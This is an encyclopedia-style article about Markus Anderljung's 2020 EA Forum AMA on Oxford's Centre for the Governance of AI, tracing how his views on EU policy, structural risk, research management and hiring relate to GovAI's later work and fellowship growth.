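# Markus Anderljung's 2020 Ask Me Anything on the Centre for the Governance of AI

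## GovAI and the question thread in September 2020

On 21 September 2020 Markus Anderljung, a project manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford, opened an online thread to answer readers' questions. GovAI worked on AI governance, the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It had nine core researchers and wanted more. In *AMA*, Anderljung (2020) answered questions about jobs, research habits and European policy, and gave a few opinions about the field. GovAI left the university the following year, so the thread has some value as a record of how one of its managers saw the centre shortly before then.

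Anderljung was writing for the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Many members are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They worry in particular about existential risks, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as risks of extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and they consider advanced AI one of the main ones.

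An "ask me anything", or AMA, is a format that began on Reddit, according to the EA Forum's *Ask Me Anything*. The host writes a post about themselves and what they would like to discuss, readers leave questions underneath, and the host replies in writing. Gertler (2021), in *Running an AMA on the EA Forum*, told users that they needed no invitation to start one. Anderljung's post went up at 11:23 UTC, according to the EA Forum's archive for that month. It received 49 points from readers' votes and 24 comments, fewer than the 77 points and 80 comments on an AMA that his Oxford colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt had posted on 28 August.

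### From Yale to Oxford

According to GovAI, the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it at Yale University in 2016. The circle was small. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a student essay from Dafoe's Yale seminar on the global politics of AI, acknowledges Jade Leung, Carrick Flynn, Baobao Zhang and Remco Zwetsloot, who all also appear in GovAI's early reports. When Dafoe spoke at a conference in Boston in 2017, the host introduced him as an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

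The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 so that philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists could study big-picture questions about human civilisation. FHI counted longtermism, effective altruism and AI governance among the ideas it had helped to start. By the mid-2010s, one of its main subjects was AI safety, the technical work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI also took up governance because even a complete technical solution would not guarantee that anyone would put it into practice.

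FHI launched a Governance of AI Program in the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018). In 2018 the programme became the "Center for the Governance of AI", a change that GovAI's report for that year said was partly meant to signal growth. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, and the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* both give 2018 as the founding date. That is correct for the centre, but the group behind it was already working in 2017. According to Sandberg, it became the largest team in FHI, which peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic.

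The core research team grew from five people in 2018 to seven in GovAI's report for 2019 and nine in 2020. For 2020, GovAI also reported 21 affiliates and collaborators, two major reports and 15 academic publications, and thanked three funders by name: Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit; and the European Research Council.

Four of the 17 publications are about subjects other than AI, including women's suffrage and war, and the forensics of genetically engineered pathogens. Another, on how AI developers can back up claims about their systems, had 59 authors, of whom three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates. The remaining 12 are still a respectable year's output for nine people. They include the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI developers promise in advance to give away a substantial part of their profits if they capture an extremely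 large share of the world economy. They also include a paper on whether publishing AI research helps defenders more than it helps those who would misuse it, which cautions against assuming that it does just because disclosure often favours defence in computer security.

### Dafoe's theory of impact

A "theory of impact" explains how a piece of work is supposed to lead to good outcomes. Four days before the AMA, Dafoe published one for AI governance as a whole on the EA Forum. The post received 262 points, and Anderljung put it first in a list of the centre's work from 2020.

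Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, was uncertain what form advanced AI would take. It might be a system far more intelligent than people, an ecology of specialised systems and services, or a general-purpose technology that transforms economies and armies much as electricity did. Someone who expects the first should concentrate on the few groups likely to build such a system. In the other two cases, the dangers and the chances to reduce them are spread across many institutions, so the field needs people who understand nuclear deterrence or competition law as well as machine learning. Since Dafoe could not rule out any of the three, he argued for a varied portfolio of expertise. He conceded that this makes prioritising harder, because a researcher who gives some weight to most subjects has many more to compare.

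Dafoe also argues in the essay that research can supply assets for the moment when somebody, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, eventually makes the decisions that count. These assets include written answers, competent advisers, and the advisers' credibility and connections. He contrasts a "product model", in which research is valuable for its answers, with a "field building model", in which it is valuable mainly for the people and networks that grow up around it. The product model suits a well-defined problem such as finding a COVID-19 vaccine. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product.

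His main illustration is the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow, technical details of the bomb and the quirks of a few individuals. Nobody could have written the right plan decades ahead. Experts who could adapt their knowledge and had the trust of the people in power would have been more useful.

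One historical case cannot establish a figure like 80%, and the good done by a better-connected field is hard to measure. But if the estimate is roughly right, GovAI's publications reflect only a small part of what the centre was trying to do, and recruiting and training people, which take up much of Anderljung's thread, were close to its main work.

### Anderljung and the vacancies

Anderljung joined GovAI in 2018. Before that he was executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden, where one of his projects was on political representation for future generations. He had also worked as a management consultant at EY in Stockholm and spent a year running the Cambridge group of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. According to his speaker biography for *Fireside Chat AI Governance*, he has a background in the history and philosophy of science, with a focus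 on evidence-based policy and the philosophy of economics.

Anderljung's job was broad from the start. GovAI's 2018 report counted him and Jade Leung together as one and a half project managers, but in *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*, the forum post sharing that report, he signed as Head of Operations & Policy Engagement. In the AMA he described his work as a mixture of recruitment, research management, policy engagement and operations.

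He also named the research he had been most involved in, nearly all of it under someone else's lead:

- Baobao Zhang ran surveys of what the public and machine learning researchers think about AI governance, and of when researchers expect various advances.
- Aaron Tucker studied what would follow if AI systems could learn as much from less data. Anderljung was a co-author of the resulting paper.
- Carolyn Ashurst and Carina Prunkl worked on a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that authors must state the possible broader impact of their work. Anderljung helped to write a guide for those authors, which drew over 14,000 views in a year when the conference received about 12,000 abstracts.
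- Stefan Torges led GovAI's response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI.
- A further project, for which he named no leader, looked for lessons in how governments and others had handled earlier powerful technologies.

Anderljung opened the thread with four openings:

- GovAI wanted a second project manager to work alongside him, with a deadline of 30 September.
- FHI wanted researchers at three levels of seniority for all its groups, GovAI included, by 19 October.
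- The Future of Humanity Foundation, a new organisation meant to support FHI, wanted a chief executive by 28 September.
- The GovAI Fellowship, a three-month placement for people testing their fit for AI governance research, would probably take applications within a month or so, for a start in January or July 2021.

The first of these deadlines fell a week after the post. The thread was therefore partly an advertisement, and Anderljung had some reason to make the positions sound attractive. Some of the timing seems to have changed. In its report on 2020, GovAI said it expected to open fellowship applications in spring 2021, though that may refer to a later round than the one Anderljung meant. The 2020 fellowship accepted seven people, about one in twenty applicants.

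### The thread as a source

In his opening statement, after the vacancies and a short biography, Anderljung listed some "potentially unusual views", which someone had encouraged him to write down to start a discussion. Four of them concern careers and the effective altruism movement. He wanted more outreach to professionals with a few years' experience, thought the movement undervalued specialisation, believed that much important research goes undone because people find it dull, and asked everyone to stop using "operations" to mean everything that is not research. Two concern policy. He thought that work on EU rules for AI might matter about as much as work on American ones, and that most AI risk is structural, coming from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from misuse or accidents. He then gave a wish list of expertise, starting with designing institutions, drafting policy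 proposals and AI forecasting.

Anderljung offered these opinions as his own, to prompt debate. Allan Dafoe directed GovAI, and Anderljung mentioned working on strategy "with Allan and the rest of the team". None of the opinions on the list can be treated as the centre's agreed position without other evidence.

Readers mostly asked about working life. Jia asked which skills a research manager needs, Misha asked what good research management looks like, and Lukas asked whether the gains from specialising continue after the first year in a role. One reader asked what the new project manager's week would be like. Another was waiting for news of an application to a different FHI programme, but Anderljung could say little about it because he was not on the selection committee.

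Fewer questions were about AI governance itself. Pablo asked what EU policy to push for and how technical people could help, and also how a postdoctoral post at FHI compares with ordinary academic jobs. A reader who was privately researching the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, asked how to make that work useful to FHI. Alexander was considering an Australian version of GovAI's survey of American opinion and asked whether local data would have any influence.

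Anderljung's answers are candid and often tentative. Asked which EU policy to support, he replied that he was "not quite sure" but that it seemed important to find out. When Lukas noticed that he had accidentally reversed the meaning of a sentence about career choices, Anderljung agreed and corrected it. The thread is therefore good evidence of what he thought that September, but weaker evidence about GovAI as an organisation, since nobody pressed him on how well the centre was doing.

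Anderljung gave no formal review of past mistakes. He came closest when he admitted that he too misused the word "operations" and said that the movement had not tried hard enough to reach established professionals. He set no target for GovAI's eventual size, although GovAI had stated ambitions for growth in its annual reports since 2018. He did not mention leaving Oxford, and he discussed the length and renewal of FHI contracts as though the arrangement would continue. His lessons about managing research were practical advice of the kind a supervisor gives a new fellow, such as making outlines early and asking for feedback in a form that is easy to give. When Misha asked for insights, Anderljung began his reply, "Not sure I've developed any deep insights yet".

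## The research priorities and what became of them

### European rules and the Brussels Effect

Anderljung suggested that work on EU policy for AI might matter as much as work on American policy, particularly over the following few years, when the European Commission would turn its White Paper on AI into law. He was comparing what extra effort could achieve in each place, so the claim does not imply that Brussels has as much power over AI as Washington.

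His reason was the Brussels Effect. As Anderljung explained it to Pablo, the mechanism works roughly like this:

1. The EU has a large domestic market that cannot move elsewhere, so companies have a strong incentive to stay in it.
2. The EU tends to pass much stricter rules than other jurisdictions, and companies must follow them at least in Europe.
3. Making separate products for separate markets sometimes does not pay, so some companies follow the European standard everywhere.
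4. Those companies then have a reason to push for the same standard in other countries, and legislators there may be tempted to adopt it.

He gave data protection and food safety as past cases. The United States could in principle do the same, but he expected it would not, because its legislators had much less appetite for regulation. He also thought the effect might fail for AI in several ways, which he did not list, and said he would be very keen to see someone start researching the question.

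Two years later Anderljung had done some of that research himself, with Charlotte Siegmann of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021. The Act was not yet in force, so they could not measure its effects. Instead, they refined a framework by the legal scholar Anu Bradford and looked at how earlier EU laws on data protection, product liability and product safety had spread.

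They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad without any legal duty to do so, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. Five factors favour the de facto effect: a large market that multinational companies serve, strict rules, a competent regulator, buyers and sellers who react little to changes in price or quality, and a high cost of maintaining separate products. A company that stays in Europe will also sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere if, outside the EU,

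> revenue from the compliant product − its variable compliance costs

is greater than

> revenue from a non-compliant product − its variable compliance costs − the fixed costs of meeting local rules − the cost of maintaining two products.

A company that stays in Europe has already paid the fixed cost of complying with EU law, so that cost doesn't affect whether it applies the rules elsewhere. That decision depends largely on what the company has to change in its product. A chatbot can easily show a disclaimer only to European users. But if compliance means training a model differently, the company needs two models to avoid applying the rules everywhere, which is expensive.

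Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect mainly among "high-risk" systems, which carry the heaviest obligations and make up an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices and some software for managing workers were good candidates, while credit scoring and many government systems were poor ones because their markets tend to be regional. Large general-purpose models might also see an effect, although the draft did not yet regulate them specifically.

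The history Siegmann and Anderljung describe weakens the last step of Anderljung's 2020 explanation. Companies under American or Californian rules have often lobbied other countries into adopting those rules, but the two knew of only one EU scheme, on environmental management, that had demonstrably spread that way. Governments have copied EU laws for other reasons, such as expecting them to be well made. More than a dozen countries adopted product liability rules like those in a 1985 European directive. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it unlikely that the US federal government would copy EU rules on AI, but plausible that some states would, particularly California.

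### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The final AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, contains a chapter on general-purpose models that Parliament and the member states added to the Commission's draft. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office was due to begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

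A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the duties. Anderljung became a vice-chair for the part on systemic risk in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and continued in 2025. In the AMA, he had been unsure which EU policy to support. Several chairs and vice-chairs shared the drafting, so no one provision can safely be credited to him. GovAI was also advising AI companies on their safety policies at the time, which raises a question about conflicts of interest.

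The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the Code's eighth commitment, a provider must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Only harmonised European standards, not the Code, can create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service has kept up to date.

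The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Shortly before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had described how its safety and transparency work fits the Code.

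This resembles the Brussels Effect in form. A company can hardly appoint someone to oversee a model's risks for its European users alone, so compliance probably carries over to the rest of the world. But many developers had already published safety frameworks, as they had promised to do at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They would probably have done some of what they now do under the Code anyway, though it is hard to say how much.

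Siegmann and Anderljung expected the high-risk rules to have the clearest effect, but this has not yet been tested. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council finally approved in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a critic who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only gained time.

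Anderljung's expectation about American legislation has held up at the federal level. In late September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a "morally binding" White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. The signatories included Meta, which had turned down the European Code. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the pact to mean that the country would stick to self-regulation for the major developers.

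At the state level, California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar bill that December. Anderljung's 2020 remark was about "the US legislator", not the states, but the 2022 report named California as likely to follow Europe. Both laws resemble the EU's rules, but this does not show that Europe inspired them, because all three build on safety frameworks that the companies already had.

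GovAI spent less time on American policymakers than on European and British ones in 2024. It ran its first fellowship in Washington in 2025 and planned an office there for 2026, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). This fits Anderljung's claim, because he stressed the years when the European Commission was writing its rules, and those years are largely over for general-purpose models.

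### Structural risk

Anderljung's view that most AI risk is structural relies on a distinction that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew in a 2019 article for Lawfare, a legal and security website. In misuse, somebody uses AI to do harm on purpose. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Structural risk arises when AI changes the circumstances in which people and states act, in ways that can lead to harm even if nobody is malicious and every system works as designed. For example, better data analysis might help a country find its rival's nuclear submarines, which would make deterrence less stable.

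Anderljung gave three examples of structural risk: technological unemployment that leads to political instability, competitive pressures, and a fall in the value of labour that undermines liberal values. He did not explain the last one. The usual argument is that rulers have a reason to respect citizens' rights when they depend on citizens' work, and less reason when machines can do that work. He did not say how he had compared structural risk with the other kinds, and no reader asked.

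By 2025 GovAI's programme looked rather different from what this view might suggest. Its research staff grew from 11 to 17 that year, and it set up two new teams, one on how frontier AI companies manage risk and one on threat modelling, or working out how AI could contribute to particular harms. The threat modelling team's work on attacks on the electrical grid, cybercrime, and chemical and biological weapons mostly concerns misuse.

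Luca Righetti, who started the threat modelling team, estimated how AI might affect the risk of bioterrorism. He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain.

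GovAI continued to study structural risk. Its researchers found that companies in the United States had on average 17% of their workforce's tasks directly exposed to large language models, or 47% if the companies partly integrated such models into their software. A task is exposed if a model could speed it up, which does not imply that the worker will lose the job. Other researchers at GovAI studied policies that let an AI company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model. GovAI counts this research as risk management, but the policies are a good example of the competitive pressure Anderljung had in mind. For 2026, GovAI planned more work on labour markets and new work on how states use AI, including for military purposes.

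Anderljung may have changed his mind. He is now GovAI's Director of Policy and Research, so the programme reflects his judgement more than it did in 2020. The 2025 report describes his own work as covering regulation, risk assessment, national security and the governance of computing power. It does not mention labour or political stability.

But a choice of projects is weak evidence of what someone thinks the largest risks are. GovAI more likely chose projects where its work could be used, though this is only an inference. Companies had promised to write safety frameworks and wanted advice on them, and regulators needed to know what to require. Researchers can also test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, while nobody has a comparable test for the erosion of liberal values. The systems have changed too, and the prospect of one helping someone make a virus was much more remote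 in 2020 than in 2025.

### Surveys of researchers and the public

A reader asked which important research people neglected because they found it dull. Anderljung named collecting data over time, doing careful historical case studies, and closely studying an important actor such as China. He thought that effective altruists tended to have "philosophical mathsy minds" and preferred conceptually hard problems, so empirical work was neglected.

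One of his examples was a survey he was helping to run. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues had asked machine learning researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence, roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In late 2019 Anderljung's group surveyed some of the same respondents again, along with new ones. He believed this was the first time anyone had asked the same people this question twice. Asking the same people makes it easier to tell whether views have changed, because a different average from a different group may only reflect who answered.

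Baobao Zhang and colleagues, including Anderljung, published the results in 2022. The researchers they surveyed in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the shift was not statistically significant.

That changed after the release of ChatGPT. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the 50% date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey the year before. These later surveys did not follow the same individuals, so differences in who replied could explain some of the shift, though 13 years is a large shift to explain that way. The forecasts are probably more useful as a record of what experts believed than as a guide to when such systems will arrive.

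Alexander asked about an Australian opinion survey. Anderljung replied that if AI turns out much like other technologies, the public will probably be a powerful actor in its governance, as it was with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Knowing what people think would help researchers understand how events might unfold. He was pessimistic about trying to change public opinion. He would have liked someone to ask what could have made nuclear power or modified crops more acceptable, and whether anyone could have foreseen the resistance.

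GovAI continued the opinion research. In January 2025 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues published a review of British and American attitudes that draws on a new database of more than 200 studies. GovAI has done less to continue the historical work. Its list of publications for 2025 includes a history of British AI policy, but no study devoted to how the public received an earlier technology.

### The expertise GovAI wanted

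Anderljung wanted work on institutional design, policy proposals and forecasting. He included one concrete project, designing a system to monitor compute, the computing power used to train and run AI.

Compute became one of GovAI's main subjects. GovAI researchers, including Anderljung, contributed to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which GovAI calls the first major report on the benefits and limits of governing AI through hardware. The paper argues for governing compute because, unlike data and algorithms, it is detectable (large installations are hard to hide), excludable (a supplier can refuse to sell chips) and quantifiable (regulators can count chips). The very concentrated supply chain for chips also makes control easier. But some of the proposed measures are far from ready, and careless ones could harm privacy or concentrate power.

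Compute was no longer one of GovAI's named workstreams in 2025, although researchers continued to study it under other headings. In one project, they forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds of training compute by 2028. Such thresholds can decide which models a law covers. Toby Ord, a GovAI board member, examined the effects of developers shifting compute from training models to running them. In that case, a rule based only on training compute could miss some very capable systems.

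Forecasting work also grew, but its focus moved from the arrival of advanced AI to particular dangers. GovAI researchers, the forecasting scholar Philip Tetlock and others asked subject experts and forecasters how better language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. GovAI reported that the models had already passed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. This is awkward for anyone who wants to base policy on expert forecasts, but it also gives governments a reason to prepare before the experts think they need to.

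GovAI's work on turning research into policy probably changed the most. Anderljung said in the AMA that GovAI's policy engagement was still at an early stage and consisted mainly of looking for especially valuable opportunities. By 2025 GovAI had staff on secondment to the British government and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and Anderljung had spent time in the UK Cabinet Office.

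Institutional design is harder to assess. Anderljung's example was a successor to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. GovAI's later work has mostly concerned ordinary regulators and checks on AI companies. Its researchers proposed a flexible British regulator for advanced AI, outside reviews of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and internal audit teams that report to company boards. Such teams resemble the "assurance" role in the EU Code, but they are common in other industries, so the drafters may not have taken the idea from GovAI.

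## Hiring, careers and the management of research

### The project manager's job

Asked about the new project manager's typical week, Anderljung replied that it depended on whom GovAI hired, because the two of them would divide his existing work according to the newcomer's skills and interests. That work had seven parts. By the end of 2025, separate staff or teams were doing most of them:

| Part of the job | What it involved in 2020 | Who did it later |
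|---|---|---|
| Operations | Budgets, grant reports, fundraising, contracts, visas, a new office, the website | A Director of Operations and their team |
| Team management | Regular check-ins, team meetings, helping people to be productive | A People Operations Team, with a research manager for the researchers |
| Recruitment | Hiring rounds, settling in new staff, supervising some fellows, getting to know possible future hires | Hiring specialists, and a Talent Development Team for the fellowships |
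| Outreach | Talks, events, a webinar series | Various staff, including a communications strategist by late 2026 |
| Research management | Checking progress, giving feedback, deciding where to publish, sometimes co-writing | A research manager, team leaders and, from January 2026, a senior editor |
| Policy engagement | Looking for especially valuable opportunities | Mostly the researchers themselves |
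| Strategy | Setting priorities with Dafoe and the team | The Executive Director and other senior leaders |

Anderljung expected the new hire to start with operations, team management, recruitment and events. Policy engagement, research management, strategy and other recruitment work would come later, once the person knew the field better. He didn't explain why recruitment was in both groups, but organising interviews takes much less knowledge of AI governance than judging a researcher's work.

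GovAI gradually divided up the work. In its annual report for 2023, GovAI (2024) described hiring a recruitment specialist and a head of operations, whose work the chief of staff had been covering. In early 2024 it put Valerie Belu, a new research management associate, in charge of the fellowships. She became Director of Talent in June 2025 and by August led a team of four, including herself.

Policy engagement is the main exception. GovAI (2026) tells applicants that its researchers do their own.

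By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed five research managers and separate staff for hiring and people operations. Anderljung, who had been Director of Policy and Research in 2025, was now Principal Researcher, and John Halstead was Director of Research.

### What a research manager needs

When Jia asked about the skills involved, Anderljung put understanding the research first. A manager should know why a question matters and how it connects to related ones, and should ideally be able to contribute to the work. Common sense and wide interests help a manager decide where to publish and see how a project might go wrong.

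He also wanted managers to have good intellectual habits, such as humility and calibration (being right about as often as one's stated confidence implies), partly because newcomers may learn them mainly from their manager. People skills matter for finding out what motivates or blocks a researcher and for handling conflicts between collaborators. The job suits someone who would rather dabble in many questions than dig into one, and who is happy to stay in the background.

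GovAI later relaxed the first requirement. *Research Manager*, its 2025 job advert for the core research team, lists research experience as a strong plus and knowledge of AI governance as desirable but not mandatory. The duties are largely organisational and include arranging mentors, holding regular one-to-one meetings and tracking goals.

GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* (2026) describes a similar post for the fellowship. Each manager meets about 15 fellows every week and makes sure they set goals and keep to a timeline, while a separate supervisor has the main responsibility for feedback on their work. GovAI expected the strongest candidates for that post to know the field already, but it dropped this expectation from a later advert, *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*.

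Anderljung's ideal manager did both jobs, which was feasible with nine researchers. One person probably couldn't follow 15 unrelated projects closely enough to do the same. But when the jobs are split, the person who sees a fellow every week may not be able to tell when the fellow's argument is going wrong.

### Advice for researchers

Misha asked how researchers should manage themselves. Much of Anderljung's answer was about not committing to a weak idea too soon. GovAI often had people, such as new fellows, write down at least five research ideas and rate each one for fit, importance, excitement and tractability (how feasible it is to make progress).

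The next step is to decide what kind of output to produce, since this determines the style, the length and the literature to read. Converting a piece from one style to another can take up to 20 hours. Researchers should also outline early and start writing before they feel ready, because ideas often seem clearer in one's head than they are. Anyone who finds it hard to start could dictate, explain the idea to a friend, or set a timer and write without editing until it goes off.

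The people with the most useful feedback tend to be busy, so Anderljung recommended making feedback easy for them to give. A researcher can tell them which parts to focus on, or send only the questions in their area of expertise. Some people would rather comment on a call or after hearing a talk than in writing.

Anderljung advised beginners to support a senior researcher's current agenda rather than seek help with their own. This clearly benefits the senior researcher, and the beginner sees how an experienced researcher thinks. He thought working as a research assistant to a great researcher was one of the best ways to learn.

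All this advice is sensible, but it comes from one manager's experience with a small number of people, and he offered no evidence that those who followed it did better. The fellowship still gives people time to compare ideas, with two weeks for exploring possible projects and ten for carrying one out. It departs from his advice to beginners by letting fellows choose their own topics, although GovAI collects suggestions from its staff and contacts.

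### The argument about specialisation

In his opening list, Anderljung wrote that most of the impact people have in a role comes after the first year. Lukas replied that most effective altruists would agree with that, so he had expected a threshold longer than a year. He asked whether somebody who changed roles every three years would achieve at least half as much as somebody who stayed.

Anderljung conceded that his real view was probably stronger than what he had written. He thought that people keep improving in a role for several years, though at a slowing rate. Their impact need not slow in the same way, because there may be thresholds. He argued that in research, the very best piece on one topic is much better than five mediocre pieces on different topics. A small, late improvement could therefore matter a great deal if it makes someone the best in their area.

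His second argument was about career capital (the skills, reputation and contacts that help someone later in their career). If a person wants a narrow kind of career capital, or few organisations can provide it, it makes sense to change roles less often. The same is true when members of a movement plan their careers together, since each can specialise more narrowly, presumably because others will cover the remaining skills. But Anderljung accepted that people should build broader career capital if they are unsure which causes matter most or if their roles demand a wide range of skills.

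The threshold argument is the most interesting of these, but it depends on the person. Someone unlikely ever to produce the best work on a topic may gain little from staying with it. Anderljung also said that much of the benefit might come from staying in the same field or organisation rather than the same role. That is a large concession, because it allows quite frequent job changes. He never answered Lukas's question about three-year switches.

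His own career fits the weaker version. He stayed with GovAI but moved from project manager to deputy director, then to running its policy and research. Lennart Heim, who did much of his work on compute, is a better example of specialising early. According to GovAI, he joined its winter fellowship with limited experience and became a leading figure in AI governance within about two years. GovAI chose his case to advertise its programmes, so it is hardly typical.

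### Recruiting experienced professionals

Anderljung argued for bringing more experienced professionals into effective altruism because they need less training than students and their own fields have already selected them for ability. He agreed with the usual objection that established professionals rarely change their plans or research agendas, while students are easier to persuade, but he thought the movement had not worked hard enough on this problem. For instance, someone with over a decade of experience might feel uncomfortable in a local group whose members were mostly very young.

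Anderljung suggested finding senior researchers who worked on adjacent topics and offering them an interesting agenda, excellent collaborators and perhaps funding. Specialist conferences could also help them see how their existing work bears on a question, and he thought the Global Priorities Institute was doing this well.

Later events partly support Anderljung's view. GovAI reported that more mid- and late-career professionals applied for its fellowship in 2024, so at least some of them are willing to move. Its cohorts have since included senior government officials and academics.

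GovAI has been slower to create a route for such people. It planned to pilot a Senior Visiting Fellowship in 2025, but in September 2026 its job advert *Talent Program Manager* still listed a senior visitor programme only as something a new employee might try. In the advert, GovAI said that experienced people are much of what the field needs most and that they often lack a clear way in. Anderljung had said something similar six years earlier.

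### The fellowship's growth

The fellowship took 12 people in 2022, up from seven in 2020. It then grew quickly, and the number of applications grew much faster:

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | about 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | about 270 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | about 220 |

There were places for about 3.6% of applicants in 2023, 0.4% in 2024 and 0.45% in 2025. The 2023 figure was close to that of the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), a nonprofit with a similar programme, which accepted 31 of 631 applicants (about 5%) for its summer fellowship that year, according to its *Hiring Retrospective* (2023).

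These ratios are rough because people apply months in advance. Applications for summer 2027, for example, closed in November 2026, so some of the 18,000 applications from 2025 were probably for places in 2026. GovAI itself gives an acceptance rate of 0.5%, based on nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places.

The number of fellows in 2025 is also uncertain, because GovAI's director gives it as 74 in the opening letter of that year's report, while the chapter on talent development gives 81. The larger number is probably right, or at least GovAI used it in its calculations. GovAI reports an increase of 125% on the previous year's 36 fellows, which makes exactly 81, and describes a planned rise to around 100 as nearly 25%. With 74 fellows, the 2025 ratio would be about 240 applications per place.

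GovAI attributes the 2024 jump in applications to growing interest in the field, but they rose more than fourteenfold in a year, so wider advertising or an easier application may also have contributed. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of how good the successful candidates are. In *Hiring Manager* (2025), GovAI admitted that the best cohort was becoming harder to identify as applications increased, and that it did not have enough capacity to vet them. For the winter 2027 fellowship, some applicants take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes before a paid work test and an interview.

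### What the fellows did afterwards

About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including technical AI safety. Because the figure covers only people who finished at least a year ago, it mainly describes the smaller cohorts from before the 2025 expansion.

In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, former fellows who responded estimated on average that the programme had sped up their careers by a year and would increase their impact by 50%. GovAI's 2026 job adverts cite a survey in which the estimated increase in impact was around 40%. About 90% of fellows say they are very likely to recommend the programme.

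None of this shows how much the fellowship achieved. GovAI picks people who already look likely to succeed, and many of them would presumably have found work in the field anyway. Former fellows cannot know what career they would have had without the programme, and those who enjoyed it may be more likely to answer a survey and to credit the programme. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative. GovAI has so many applicants that it should easily find such a group, though persuading them to answer questions might be harder.

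Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides a partial check from an outside dataset of 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 118 from GovAI. Twelve of the GovAI fellows, or 10%, went on to another fellowship, close to the average of 11%. Clay found this rather inefficient. A commenter disagreed, saying that some people might need six months to change careers rather than three.

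Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine programmes were working in AI safety. This is compatible with GovAI's 60%, because Clay counted a broader field and did not check what people were doing exactly a year after they finished. He made the estimate quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. He had no measure of what the alumni would have done otherwise.

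### "Operations" and the Applied Track

Anderljung objected to calling all non-research work "operations" because the word lumps together many different skills, which probably leads people to undervalue them. His list of duties includes arranging visas and helping researchers through difficult projects, two tasks that have little in common.

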